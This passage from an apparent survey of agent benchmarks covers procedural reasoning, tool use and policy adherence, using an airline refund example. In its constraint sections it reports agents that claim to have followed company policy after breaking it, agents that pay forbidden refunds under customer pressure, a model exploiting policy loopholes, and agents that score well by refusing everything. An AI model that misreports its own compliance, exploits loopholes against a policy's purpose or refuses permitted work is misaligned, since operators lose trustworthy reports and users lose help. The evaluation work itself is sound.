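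Strict scoring is fair only if wikiHow's order is the only valid one, and often it isn't. Three bookings, for example, can be looked up in six equally good orders, so an agent that picked one at random would match the answer key one time in six. An order that the policy requires, such as confirmation before payment, is also a constraint. Rahmani and colleagues accept that a different order can be valid. Their answer key also has flaws. GPT-4.1 removed steps it considered unnecessary and rearranged others, and when three people checked 200 of the edited procedures, a majority judged only 81.5% of them correct.

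The last column of the table also suggests that the reordering score is too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid procedure for 92% of goals, as scored by a judge that accepts harmless changes of order. A model that misunderstood the order of 37% of procedures probably could not do that, though writing steps in sequence may be easier than unscrambling them. The judge is also fallible, and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a test sample.

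Another possibility is that models remember the wikiHow articles. To check, Rahmani and colleagues built a second set from 214 procedures published in 2026. They conclude that memorisation probably has limited influence, because model rankings barely changed and average scores on the two multiple-choice tasks and on finding the wrong step fell by less than two points. However, reordering scores fell by 8.3 points on average, and by about 20 for Gemini 3 Flash, even after the researchers matched the two sets for subject and length. The new procedures may be harder to order, but memorisation would also produce a fall like this.

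Across the 14 configurations, reordering accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of valid whole procedures, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that such tasks could indicate planning quality with little evaluation effort. That seems reasonable for ranking models, since reordering needs no judge, but the correlation doesn't show that ordering steps and devising them are the same ability. The other four tasks have correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with the same measure, as one would expect if stronger models were better at everything.

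Comparing models of similar strength is more informative. The two versions of Qwen3 4B are about equally good at finding wrong steps, and the original is slightly better at reordering. Yet the original writes a valid procedure for only 11% of goals, compared with 57% for the Instruct version. It seems to understand procedures about as well as the Instruct version but to be much worse at devising them. Formatting could also explain part of the gap, because an output that the scoring program can't read counts as a failure.

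Similar doubts apply to the gap-filling scores. Qwen3 14B scores 24.9%, which is no better than guessing among four options, although it gets 53.9% when the missing step is the last one. The prompt asks for a "step index", which a model could read as the position of the gap instead of the number of the option. If so, some of the errors come from misreading the question rather than misunderstanding the procedure.

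### Devising a procedure from a goal

An agent that receives only a goal has to work out the steps itself. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (APB; Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,209 cases. In 1,109 of them, a model reads a request and a list of tool descriptions, then writes a complete plan with every tool call in order, without running any tools. In another 900, the model sees the trace of a half-finished task and proposes the next one to three actions. The remaining cases include irrelevant tools, a broken tool, or a request that the model can't fulfil. An LLM judge grades the plans using a reference solution as a guide, but can accept other solutions.

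All 12 models did worse at writing whole plans than at choosing the next actions. GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans right and 77.4% of next actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 64.1% and 77.3%. The gap was much larger for GPT-4o, which got 19.5% and 57.6%.

Which of these matters more depends on the agent's job. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes designs ranging from agents that commit to a full plan before acting to those that plan one step at a time. Where a system falls in that range depends on how uncertain its environment is. In the refund conversation, the agent can't plan for M3TR8D until the customer mentions it, so it mostly needs to choose the next action well. A written industrial procedure with all its inputs known at the start is closer to the whole-plan test.

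Sometimes the right plan is to refuse. GPT-5 declined 80% of requests with contradictory constraints but 40% of those missing vital information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 16% of requests for which the researchers had removed the necessary tools. An outcome check on a live agent could easily miss these failures to refuse, as it can on τ-bench's refusal tasks.

APB doesn't require models to operate tools, but they still have to choose tools and follow rules. The judge marks six kinds of error, including tool misuse and constraint violations. In GPT-5's whole plans, constraint violations were the most common fault, at 16.4%, compared with 6.3% for faulty logic and 2.3% for misused tools. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to a subset of cases, the share of GPT-5's whole plans that were correct fell from 77% to 55%. A model that knows the steps can therefore still get a low APB score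 because it picks the wrong tool for one of them or overlooks a rule.

### Whether better plans led to better runs

A planning test is more useful if its scores have some bearing on what agents do with real tools. Sun and colleagues checked this on 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, a benchmark that scores how closely an agent's trace resembles a reference. Each of three models first wrote a plan and executed it. Then Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plan using APB's error categories, the model revised it, and the researchers ran the revised version. In this table, the scores for both benchmarks are out of 100:

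| Benchmark and model | Correct plans, before → after | Run score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 56 → 63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL 235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 58 → 61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 62 → 69 |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL 235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |

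The gains in planning carried over to the run score, but they were much smaller there. On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 points and the run score by only 3 to 7. With 200 tasks per benchmark, a three-point gain could be due to chance, but all six comparisons go in the same direction. The plan scores may also be inflated, because the critique and the grading use the same error categories.

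The experiment is weaker evidence about how well these models plan unaided. Gemini 3 Pro is a much better planner than any of the three models it criticised, so part of the improvement comes from its help. Writing a plan first helped less on its own, and on ToolSandbox it lowered Qwen3-VL's score from 80.7 to 79.1. Sun and colleagues didn't run this experiment with the strongest planners in their comparison, so it is unclear whether a model that already plans well would gain anything.

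If each τ²-bench task scores either 0 or 1, the results also give the minimum share of tasks on which plan correctness and task success differed. GPT-4o's first plans were correct on 35% of tasks, yet it succeeded on 56%. So on at least 21% of tasks it succeeded with a plan that the judge had rejected, perhaps because it adjusted as results came in. After revision, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correct plan for 83.5% of tasks but succeeded on only 69%, so it failed at least 14.5% of tasks despite a correct plan. Unless the judge was wrong about those plans, the agent must have lost its place in the plan, mishandled a tool or broken a rule.

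## Tool use and how to test it apart from reasoning

An agent with a correct plan can still fail by mishandling a tool. This table divides tool use into five stages and gives a common metric for each, along with an example of how an agent could fail at that stage in the airline refund task, where only K7QX2M is eligible.

| Stage | Usual metric | Example failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call a tool | Share of correct decisions to call or not | The agent tells the customer that M3TR8D is refundable without looking it up |
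| Finding and choosing the tool | Share of correct choices, or how high the right tool ranks in a search | It issues travel credit instead of a refund |
| Filling in the arguments | Match with the correct arguments, or whether the call runs | It enters $24 instead of $240 |
| Reading the result | Accuracy at telling success from different kinds of error | The refund comes back as "pending approval" and the agent treats it as paid |
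| Relying on the result | Share of answers that agree with the tool's output | The tool gives a ten-day wait for the money and the agent promises five |

Arguments are harder to score than the table suggests. A program can check that a call has the right structure, but Mohammadi and colleagues note that such a check can miss a wrong value. Some benchmarks therefore run the call and check the result. An agent that enters M3TR8D would pass both checks, because the refund tool pays out on any valid booking number. Catching this error would require comparing the agent's arguments with the correct ones.

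### Testing each stage from a correct start

In an ordinary run, one mistake can spoil every stage after it. If an agent picks the travel-credit tool, the tester never learns whether it would have entered the right refund amount. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *T-Eval*, avoided this by starting most of their tests from a correct partial solution. They collected 553 requests with solutions that people had checked, and cut them into 23,305 short tests of six abilities:

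- PLAN: write the whole sequence of tool calls
- REASON: write the next thought
- RETRIEVE: choose the next tool
- UNDERSTAND: fill in the arguments for the next call
- INSTRUCT: put a given tool and given arguments into the required format
- REVIEW: decide whether a result achieved its goal and, if not, what kind of error occurred

GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 86.4 out of 100, with GPT-3.5 close behind at 84.0. But on REVIEW, which tests whether a model recognizes that a call has failed, GPT-4 scored 94.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 75.6, a much larger gap that the overall scores don't show.

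The comparison may also be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 generated the reference solutions, which people then filtered. When answering in plain text, GPT-3.5 scored 98.3 on RETRIEVE and GPT-4 scored 91.3. Some of GPT-4's errors could be reasonable choices that GPT-3.5 didn't make.

Chen and colleagues ran most tests in both plain text and JSON. Qwen-72B scored 84.5 on UNDERSTAND in plain text but 66.1 in JSON. It scored 98.3 on INSTRUCT in JSON, where it only had to write out a call already chosen for it, so it had no general trouble with the format. Stricter marking of the JSON answers may explain part of the gap. But choosing arguments and formatting them may also be harder when done together, in which case scores for separate stages overstate how well a model makes a whole call.

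Other stage-by-stage designs appeared at about the same time. *TaskBench* (2023) divides the work into breaking down the task, selecting tools and predicting their parameters, and *ToolEyes* (2024) includes a stage for organizing the final answer. *ToLeaP* (2025) gives results for newer open models on Chen and colleagues' tests. Qwen2.5 7B scored 98.7 on INSTRUCT in JSON, but its RETRIEVE score fell from 93.6 in plain text to 62.5 in JSON, so the format problem remained. Many later benchmarks examine one stage more closely or score all the calls in a complete run.

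### Deciding whether to call a tool

An agent that shouldn't call a tool yet may need to ask a question instead. In *RealControlBench* (2026), the agent should call a tool for 1,226 of the 3,109 requests, ask for a missing detail for 873, and hold back for 1,010 because no suitable tool is available. If a customer with two bookings writes only "refund my flight", the agent should ask which one. A metric that records only whether the agent called a tool would score an agent that asked the same as one that gave up.

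Even top models sometimes call tools that are irrelevant to the task. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, top models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average.

Whether a tool is necessary can also depend on the model, since a strong model can solve arithmetic problems unaided that a weak one can't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without a calculator. They counted the calculator as necessary for a model on a given problem if any of its ten answers was wrong. When they then made a calculator available, the models' decisions about whether to use it disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of problems. Qwen3 8B's errors were mostly unnecessary calls (38.2% of problems), while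 Llama 3.2 3B's were mostly failures to make necessary calls (39.0%).

Of these two errors, a missing calculator call is more serious because it can lead to a wrong answer, while an unnecessary one only wastes a little time. The standard is also strict, because a model that is right nine times out of ten without the tool still counts as needing it. The difficulty doesn't arise for facts that exist only in a company's database, such as whether M3TR8D has insurance, because the refund agent always has to look them up.

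Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a tool. They conclude that most mismatches occur because the model doesn't act on information it already has. This alone would be weak evidence, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports an intervention in which a similar classifier chose how each response began, which gave a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency than prompting did. The information therefore seems usable, and some missing calls may not be failures to recognize the need for a tool.

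### Finding and choosing the right tool

Adding irrelevant tools, as Amazon's researchers did in SOP-Bench, measures how much the extra choice lowers performance but doesn't explain why an agent picks the wrong tool. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) uses decoys that resemble a real tool but have one specific flaw, such as old data or a required input that the agent can't supply. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, a decoy with an inflated description, instead of `convert_units`.

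Across eight models, the average share of calls that went to decoys ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The six larger models called decoys with inflated descriptions in 21.6% of the tasks that included one. They called decoys with an outdated version or date in only 0.9% of the tasks that included one, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 25.5%.

Not all of these choices are clearly mistakes. One type of decoy requires a login that its description doesn't mention, so an agent may only find out by trying it. Anand and Chattaraj count the attempt as falling for the decoy, but they separately record whether the agent then switched to a correct tool.

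A model that is good at finding tools may be bad at calling them. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured these skills separately in agents that traded with pretend money in live share and cryptocurrency markets for about 30 days. Each agent always had five basic tools, including one for placing trades, and could search a pool of 305 for others.

The researchers gave every tool in the pool a relevance score q from 0 to 4 in advance. If a search returns a set S of tools, leaving out the five basic ones, its routing quality is

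RQ = (sum of q over the tools in S) / (4 × number of tools in S)

The valid call rate is the share of calls that work. A call fails if it has invalid arguments, returns an error or nothing at all, or pointlessly repeats an earlier call. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Routing quality | Valid call rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.805 | 0.666 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
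| Qwen3-Max | 0.736 | 0.978 |

Of the four models, Qwen3-Max was the worst at finding relevant tools, but almost all of its calls worked. Grok-4.20 was better at finding tools, but a third of its calls failed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding and calling tools are distinct points of failure. None of the models called a tool that didn't exist, so Grok-4.20's failed calls must have had other causes.

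The definitions of the two measures could also explain the difference between them. The valid call rate includes calls to the five basic tools, while routing quality excludes them. An agent that rarely looked beyond the basic tools could have a high valid call rate simply because it kept using reliable ones, and a low routing quality because a trading round without a scorable search counts as zero. The relevance scores also measure relevance to trading in general, so a search can score well without finding the tool the agent needed at that moment. With only four models, the table shows that the two measures can differ a lot, but it provides little evidence of how closely they are related in general.

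### Scoring the calls in a complete run

A model can call the wrong tools and still give the right answer from memory. He, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, therefore compare the model's tool calls with a reference solution as well as checking the answer. They wrote 5,670 requests for 1,228 tools in ten domains, such as travel and finance. Some requests need several independent calls, while others need a chain in which one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. The main metrics are:

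- exact match: whether the model called exactly the reference tools, in the right order if they form a chain
- inclusion: the share of the reference tools that it called
- usage: whether the arguments match the reference
- accuracy: whether an LLM judge accepts the final answer as matching the reference

On indirectly worded requests, GPT-5 mini had an accuracy of 38.0% but an exact match of only 15.5%, so in at least 22.5% of cases it reached the right answer with a different set of tools. Some of these answers could have come from memory, but others could involve harmless extra calls, which exact match penalizes as heavily as missing ones and an outcome check would ignore. In one example, a model asked about Zurich's airport also fetched a list of every airport code.

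GPT-5 mini's exact match was 81.7% on directly worded requests with independent calls and 69.3% on chained calls. He and colleagues attribute such differences to the dependencies between steps. They also found that exact match fell as requests needed more tools, most steeply between three and five tools.

Sometimes an agent fails because the model was never shown the tools it needed. When there are too many tools to list in a prompt, developers often use a separate search program to pick a shortlist before the model starts. On indirect requests, three such programs found only about 58% of the necessary tools, even when they searched only the right domain. Claude 4's exact match was 44.5% when it was given all of that domain's tools, but about 3% when it was given a shortlist. It was 47.2% when Claude 4 worked as a ReAct agent with a new search before each step.

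*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether each call could run, so it needs no reference solution, and an agent can take an unusual route and still get full marks. A call can run if the tool is available, the arguments fit its format, any preconditions hold, and any value taken from an earlier step exists.

One study tested an agent that used GPT-5.4 to write a plan and then followed it without checking it. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, the agent succeeded 94% of the time. But only 47% of its runs contained only valid calls, meaning calls that could be executed, so at least 47% of all its runs succeeded despite an invalid call. Checking the plan before execution raised the share of fully valid runs to 94%.

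This method would miss a refund on M3TR8D, though, because the call runs perfectly.

### Whether the agent uses the result

If a tool returns a fact that the model already knows, a correct answer doesn't show whether it came from the tool or from memory. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) therefore makes its tools return unexpected values. In one example, a tool gives a share price of $247.83 when the model's training data would suggest about $180. An answer of $247.83 almost certainly came from the tool, because the model would be very unlikely to guess it. An answer of $180 suggests that the model relied on memory, although Soni doesn't claim to know where a wrong value came from.

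The benchmark has 1,000 single-question tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each domain, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are controls that the model should answer without one, such as a request to explain how dollar-cost averaging works. The model has nine tools and decides whether to call one. If it does, the software returns a planted value, and the model must then write its answer without further calls.

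A response to a task that requires a tool gets one of four labels:

- Correct: the model called the expected tool and used its result
- Tool-Skip: the model made no valid call
- Result-Ignore: the model called the tool but didn't use the result
- Output-Fabrication: the model used the tool but added invented data

On the controls, the possible labels are "correct", "wrong answer" and "Unnecessary-Tool-Use". A rule-based program and two LLM judges each label every response, and the majority label is used. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

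These are results for five of the 19 models, in percent. The last column covers the controls, and the others cover the tasks that require a tool:

| Model | Correct | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary-Tool-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
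| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 scored highest, though its lead over the next two models was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini but not the largest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Qwen2.5 72B got 98.0% of the controls right, while Llama 3.1 70B, which is about the same size, got 8.9%. A correct explanation counts as a failure if the model called a tool first, so this gap doesn't mean that Llama 3.1 70B knew less. Cheng and colleagues' objection to fixed labels is weaker here, since a tool that looks up share prices wouldn't help any model explain an investment strategy.

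Most failures by the stronger models have the label Tool-Skip, which mixes the decision to call a tool with the choice of tool. The LLM judges were told to use it both when a model calls no tool and when it calls a tool other than the expected one. Llama 3.1 8B got this label on 21% of the questions that needed a tool. It probably called the wrong tool in many of these cases, since it called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't need one.

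Result-Ignore is a cleaner measure because it applies only after the right call. Among responses without the Tool-Skip label, Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result in 38% and Llama 3.1 70B in 15%. None of the other 17 models exceeded about 7%. By the rule-based program's labels alone, the median rate for those 17 models was 12.2% on finance tasks and 0.7% on cybersecurity tasks. The gap may arise because models remember share prices better, but the program also checks for the expected text in the answer, so it can wrongly label a result as ignored when the answer rounds or rewords the figure.

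The test measures constraint adherence as well as tool use, because the finance prompt requires the model to treat the tool's output as the truth and never substitute a remembered value. A model that answers $180 has therefore ignored a result and broken an explicit rule. Without that rule, some distrust of the tool would be sensible. If a tool returned a refund of $24,000 on a $240 ticket, a good agent would check the amount before paying it.

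### Where tool use becomes planning

Mohammadi and colleagues count ordering several tools as planning. If that is right, T-Eval's PLAN test and TRAJECT-Bench's scores for chains measure procedural reasoning, even though both papers present their benchmarks as tests of tool use. T-Eval's RETRIEVE test measures a mixture of the two, because a model given the correct steps so far still has to work out what comes next.

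A test limited to one tool call can still depend on planning. In the first of the failed refund runs, the agent never opened the record for M3TR8D. It may not have realized that the eligibility check applied to each booking, in which case it had no reason to make the call. A tester who looked only at that point in the trace could mistake this for a failure to use a necessary tool.

A tester can remove procedural reasoning from any stage by supplying the step:

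- For the decision to call a tool, ask one self-contained question, as ToolFailBench does.
- For the choice of tool, state exactly what the call should achieve.
- For arguments, put every necessary value in the request, such as "refund $240 on booking K7QX2M".
- For reading and using a result, supply the result of a correct call.

If the agent still enters M3TR8D after being told to refund K7QX2M, the fault is in tool use. If it makes that mistake only in the full conversation, it has probably lost track of which booking it cleared.

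Three parts of tool use can't be tested this way: choosing the next tool when the request gives only a goal, taking an argument from the right earlier result, and deciding whether any checks remain. Each consists of working out or keeping track of steps, so supplying the answer would remove what the tester wanted to measure.

The paired requests from He and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Both requests in a pair need the same independent calls, but one spells them out and the other only hints at them, for example by asking for hotels with a "good record" instead of telling the agent to sort by review score. On the indirect requests, Claude 4's exact match fell from 84.6% to 44.5%, while its argument score fell only from 83.9% to 79.4%. The argument score seems to cover only the reference tools that the model called, since it is higher than the share of those tools that it called.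 Most of the extra difficulty was therefore in working out which calls the user wanted, so an agent that did badly on the indirect requests might have no trouble operating the tools.

Models tend to do best on the parts of tool use that are easiest to isolate. In ToLeaP, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a small open model, scored about 99 on INSTRUCT. Most models in ToolFailBench also used a result reliably once they had made the right tool call. The initial decision is an exception, since even when each task was a single self-contained question with only nine tools available, the 17 models other than Llama failed to call the right tool on 12% to 29% of the tasks that required one.

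## Constraint adherence and how to test it

A constraint is a stated limit on how a task may be done. An agent can work out the right steps and make every tool call correctly but still break a constraint its operator has set. Policies contain several kinds of constraint, and a tester has to look for evidence in a different place to check each kind.

| Kind | Example from the airline | Where the evidence is |
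|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never reveal another customer's booking | Any call or message in the trace |
| Precondition | Refund a booking only if it is eligible | The booking's record at the moment of the refund |
| Order | Get the customer's yes before paying | The positions of the two events in the trace |
| Resource limit | Make at most ten tool calls per customer | A count of the calls |
| Format | State the refund in dollars | The final message |

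Checking the final database will usually catch a broken precondition, because the violation leaves behind a refund that shouldn't exist, but it will miss most other kinds of violations.

Policies also contain duties, such as sending a receipt after every refund. An agent violates a prohibition as soon as it takes the forbidden action, whatever it does later, but violates a duty only if it hasn't fulfilled it by the end of the run.

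### Rules about order

Some rules about order are part of the procedure. An agent can't read a flight's status until it has opened the booking's record, so no policy needs to state that order. But the refund tool pays out whether or not the customer has said yes, so getting the customer's agreement first matters only because the policy requires it.

A tester can therefore treat a rule as a constraint if the agent could finish the job in the wrong order. This test works for most rules, but not for the eligibility check. The agent has to open the record to know whether booking M3TR8D is eligible, but it can pay the refund without knowing. An agent that skips the check has failed at procedural reasoning if it didn't realize that the rule applied to this booking, and at constraint adherence if it did.

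### An agent that does nothing

An agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score on any test made up only of prohibitions. If it tells every customer "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", it never pays a forbidden refund, pays too early or makes too many tool calls.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *AgentLTL* with a grounding rule, which requires every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer to appear in something a tool returned. They gave three open-weight models tools for reading files and asked them where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. In a stricter prompt, they told the models to answer only from what they had retrieved, or decline.

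With the stricter prompt, the share of Gemma 4 31B's answers that followed the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. But only 3.4% of its answers were both grounded and correct. Most of the newly compliant answers were refusals, which contain no file paths or numbers and so can't break the rule.

A test of adherence also needs to measure how often the agent does the work when the rules allow it. A simple design is to write two versions of each request, one permitted and one forbidden. An agent that always declines, or always does what the customer asks, will then fail one version of each request.

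### Inability and disregard

Suppose three agents refund M3TR8D. The first overlooked the eligibility rule in a long policy, the second applied the rule but misread the purchase date, and the third correctly determined that the refund was forbidden but issued it under pressure from the customer. A shorter policy might help the first agent, and a tool that calculates the ticket's age might help the second, but neither would help the third.

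Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Notes by Lex's *LLM agents do not reliably follow company policies* summarizes a study by Panavas and colleagues (2026) of agents doing office work under company rules. Some agents skipped a required check and assumed that it had passed. Others ran the check and then ignored its result. The agents that ran the check evidently knew it was required, so ignorance of the rule can't explain their failure, although they may have misread the result. The agents also frequently reported that they had followed the policy when they had broken it, so asking an agent afterwards is a poor way to find out what happened.

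A component test can narrow down why an agent broke a rule. The tester gives the agent the policy and the record for M3TR8D and asks only whether a refund is allowed. If the agent answers wrongly, it can't apply the rule. If it answers correctly but pays the refund during a full conversation, it either lost track of the rule or disregarded it. The written reasoning may show which, as it did for the agent that called the refund forbidden and then paid it.

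### The letter and the purpose of a policy

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, behaved unexpectedly on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline doesn't allow changes to flights on basic economy tickets, so the expected response was to refuse such requests. However, the policy lets passengers change cabin on any ticket, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* explains. The agent first upgraded the customer to a better cabin, then changed the flights under that cabin's rules.

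Anthropic's announcement called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)", as the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) points out, but the system card itself, Anthropic's report on its evaluations of the model, calls it a loophole. In passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the card also describes a second loophole, in which the agent did not count cancelling and rebooking as a modification. Both loopholes lowered the model's score because the answer key expected a refusal.

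No single step broke a written rule, so the agent would pass a test of the letter of the policy. It is harder to say whether the agent defeated the policy's purpose. If the airline sells inflexible tickets cheaply to charge more for flexible ones, a customer who pays for the upgrade has arguably bought the flexibility. But if the agent then moved the customer back to the cheaper cabin, the rule would have no effect. The benchmark's materials don't settle the question. In an example published with the original τ-bench, the agent refuses to change a basic economy flight and proposes cancelling and rebooking instead.

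I'm inclined to blame the policy's wording more than the model, because of a further result in the system card.

Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated more explicitly that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. A benchmark that scores agents on whether they follow a rule's purpose should therefore state that purpose in the policy.

Some policies can't be followed because their rules conflict. An agent has to break one of the rules, so the violation can't be used to measure its adherence. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks lists policy contradictions among their known faults.

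### Rules written as both prompt and code

The University of California's *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Amazon's SOP-Bench, avoids some of these problems because every rule is written twice, once in ordinary language for the agent and once as code in a program the agent can't see. The code serves as the answer key, so the benchmark needs no LLM judge. *SOPBench* covers seven kinds of customer service, with 167 tools and more than 900 test cases.

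*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, explains the method in detail. Each request is for one main action, such as transferring money or booking a driving test. The action has conditions, and the agent can verify each one with a tool. Before booking a driving test, for example, the agent must verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. Other actions require only one of several conditions to be met, or require the agent to verify the conditions in a fixed order.

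To create test cases, the researchers choose which conditions hold, and a language model writes a matching request and database. If an action requires three conditions to hold, there are eight possible combinations, and only one permits the action. Because the benchmark includes permitted cases, an agent can't pass it by always refusing.

The benchmark then applies three checks to each run:

- Permission: whether the conditions were met each time the agent took a main action.
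- Final database: whether it matches the one that the coded rules produce.
- Order of verifications: whether the agent made every required verification before the main action. The program compares the trace with a graph in which arrows connect each action to the verifications it depends on.

A run passes only if it passes all three. Here is how they would apply to four airline runs with one refund request each, assuming that the agent has already verified the customer's identity:

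| Run | Permission | Database | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up K7QX2M, then refunds it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds K7QX2M without looking it up | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Looks up K7QX2M, then declines | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Looks up M3TR8D, then refunds it | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The agent that refunds K7QX2M without looking it up has made a lucky guess. The booking was eligible, so the refund was permitted and the database is correct. Only the check on the order of actions detects the mistake. The same habit would have cost the airline money if the customer had asked about M3TR8D.

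The design can't easily test whether the agent gets the customer's explicit confirmation, because every condition needs a tool to verify it. By default, the agent also receives the customer's whole request at the start and no further messages after that.

Tool skill had only a limited effect on the AgentOrca results, because agents rarely made faulty tool calls. Their most common failure was to skip verifications or make them in the wrong order, followed by misjudging whether the action was allowed. But the agents had to pick out the relevant tools and rules from a long prompt covering the whole domain. When Li and colleagues supplied only the relevant ones, every model except GPT-4o improved noticeably. Some verifications also have conditions of their own, so the agent has to work out a chain of steps. SOPBench therefore mostly tests adherence and procedural reasoning together.

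One AgentOrca experiment comes closer to measuring disregard. A simulated customer kept trying to persuade the agent to take forbidden actions. On healthcare tasks, this lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 82% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51% to 26%. An agent that could apply the rules without this pressure presumably still understood them under it, although a longer conversation also gives the agent more to keep track of.

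The scores are now mostly of historical interest. In the June 2025 version, the reasoning model o4-mini-high was among the best of 18 models, while other strong models passed 30% to 50% of cases.

### Rules in temporal logic

SOPBench's graph handles verifications that must come before an action. Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL can express a wider range of rules because it uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or a later one". For example, G(search → F cite) requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation.

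A tester could write the airline's rule about looking up bookings like this:

∀b: ¬refund(b) W lookup(b)

W stands for "weak until". The rule means that, for every booking b, the agent must not refund b until it has looked up b. If it never looks up b, it must never refund b.

The first of the failed refund runs has this trace, leaving out the messages:

| Step | Tool call |
|---|---|
| 0 | verify_customer |
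| 1 | lookup(K7QX2M) |
| 2 | refund(K7QX2M) |
| 3 | refund(M3TR8D) |

The program substitutes each booking number for b and checks the results one at a time. For K7QX2M, the lookup at step 1 comes before the refund at step 2, so the rule holds. For M3TR8D, the agent issues a refund at step 3 but never does a lookup, so the rule fails. The tester learns which rule the agent broke and on which booking.

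The other two failed runs would pass, because both agents looked up M3TR8D before refunding it. Catching them requires a second rule that any refund must follow a lookup that shows the booking is eligible. AgentLTL can express this too, because its rules can refer to what a tool returned. But its traces contain only tool calls, so a rule about the customer's confirmation would work only if a tool recorded it.

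The grounding rule from the Python experiment has a similar form, but it covers every item in the final answer instead of every booking. If an agent promises the refund in 5 days and no tool returned a 5, it has broken the rule. But a 5 that a tool returned for something else, such as a gate number, might satisfy it. An LLM judge that read the traces from that experiment was stricter and considered 6.4% of answers fully supported, while 20.9% passed the rule.

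A run's compliance score is the share of rules that it keeps, with each rule weighted by importance:

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open-weight models on 12 types of procedure, such as loops and branching instructions. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names like `tool_a`, so knowledge of a subject doesn't help. A program carries out each procedure correctly, and the benchmark derives its rules from the resulting trace. These are results for three of the models, in percent:

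| Model | Right branch | Arguments given in prompt | Overall order | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 99.8 | 100 | 62.2 | 90.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 86.2 | 99.2 | 68.6 | 87.4 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6 | 98.1 | 15.3 | 73.5 | 94.4 |

The compliance score covers all three abilities, since choosing a branch is procedural reasoning and filling in arguments is tool use. The separate columns are more useful because they show that overall order was the weakest category for all seven models, while most had little trouble with arguments.

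DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results also raise the question of whether the required order always matters. The model answered 94% of tasks correctly but satisfied only 15% of the checks on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often make calls in parallel when they should make them in sequence. If the answer is still right, those calls probably didn't depend on each other's results. An operator might still have good reasons to require a particular order, such as a safety check before a prescription, but the order in a single correct trace can also be arbitrary.

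### Rewarding compliance in training

Because the compliance score gives partial credit, it can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 300 short examples and tested it on the full benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and its compliance score rose from 56.2% to 77.5%. On 39 tasks with two patterns that it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%.

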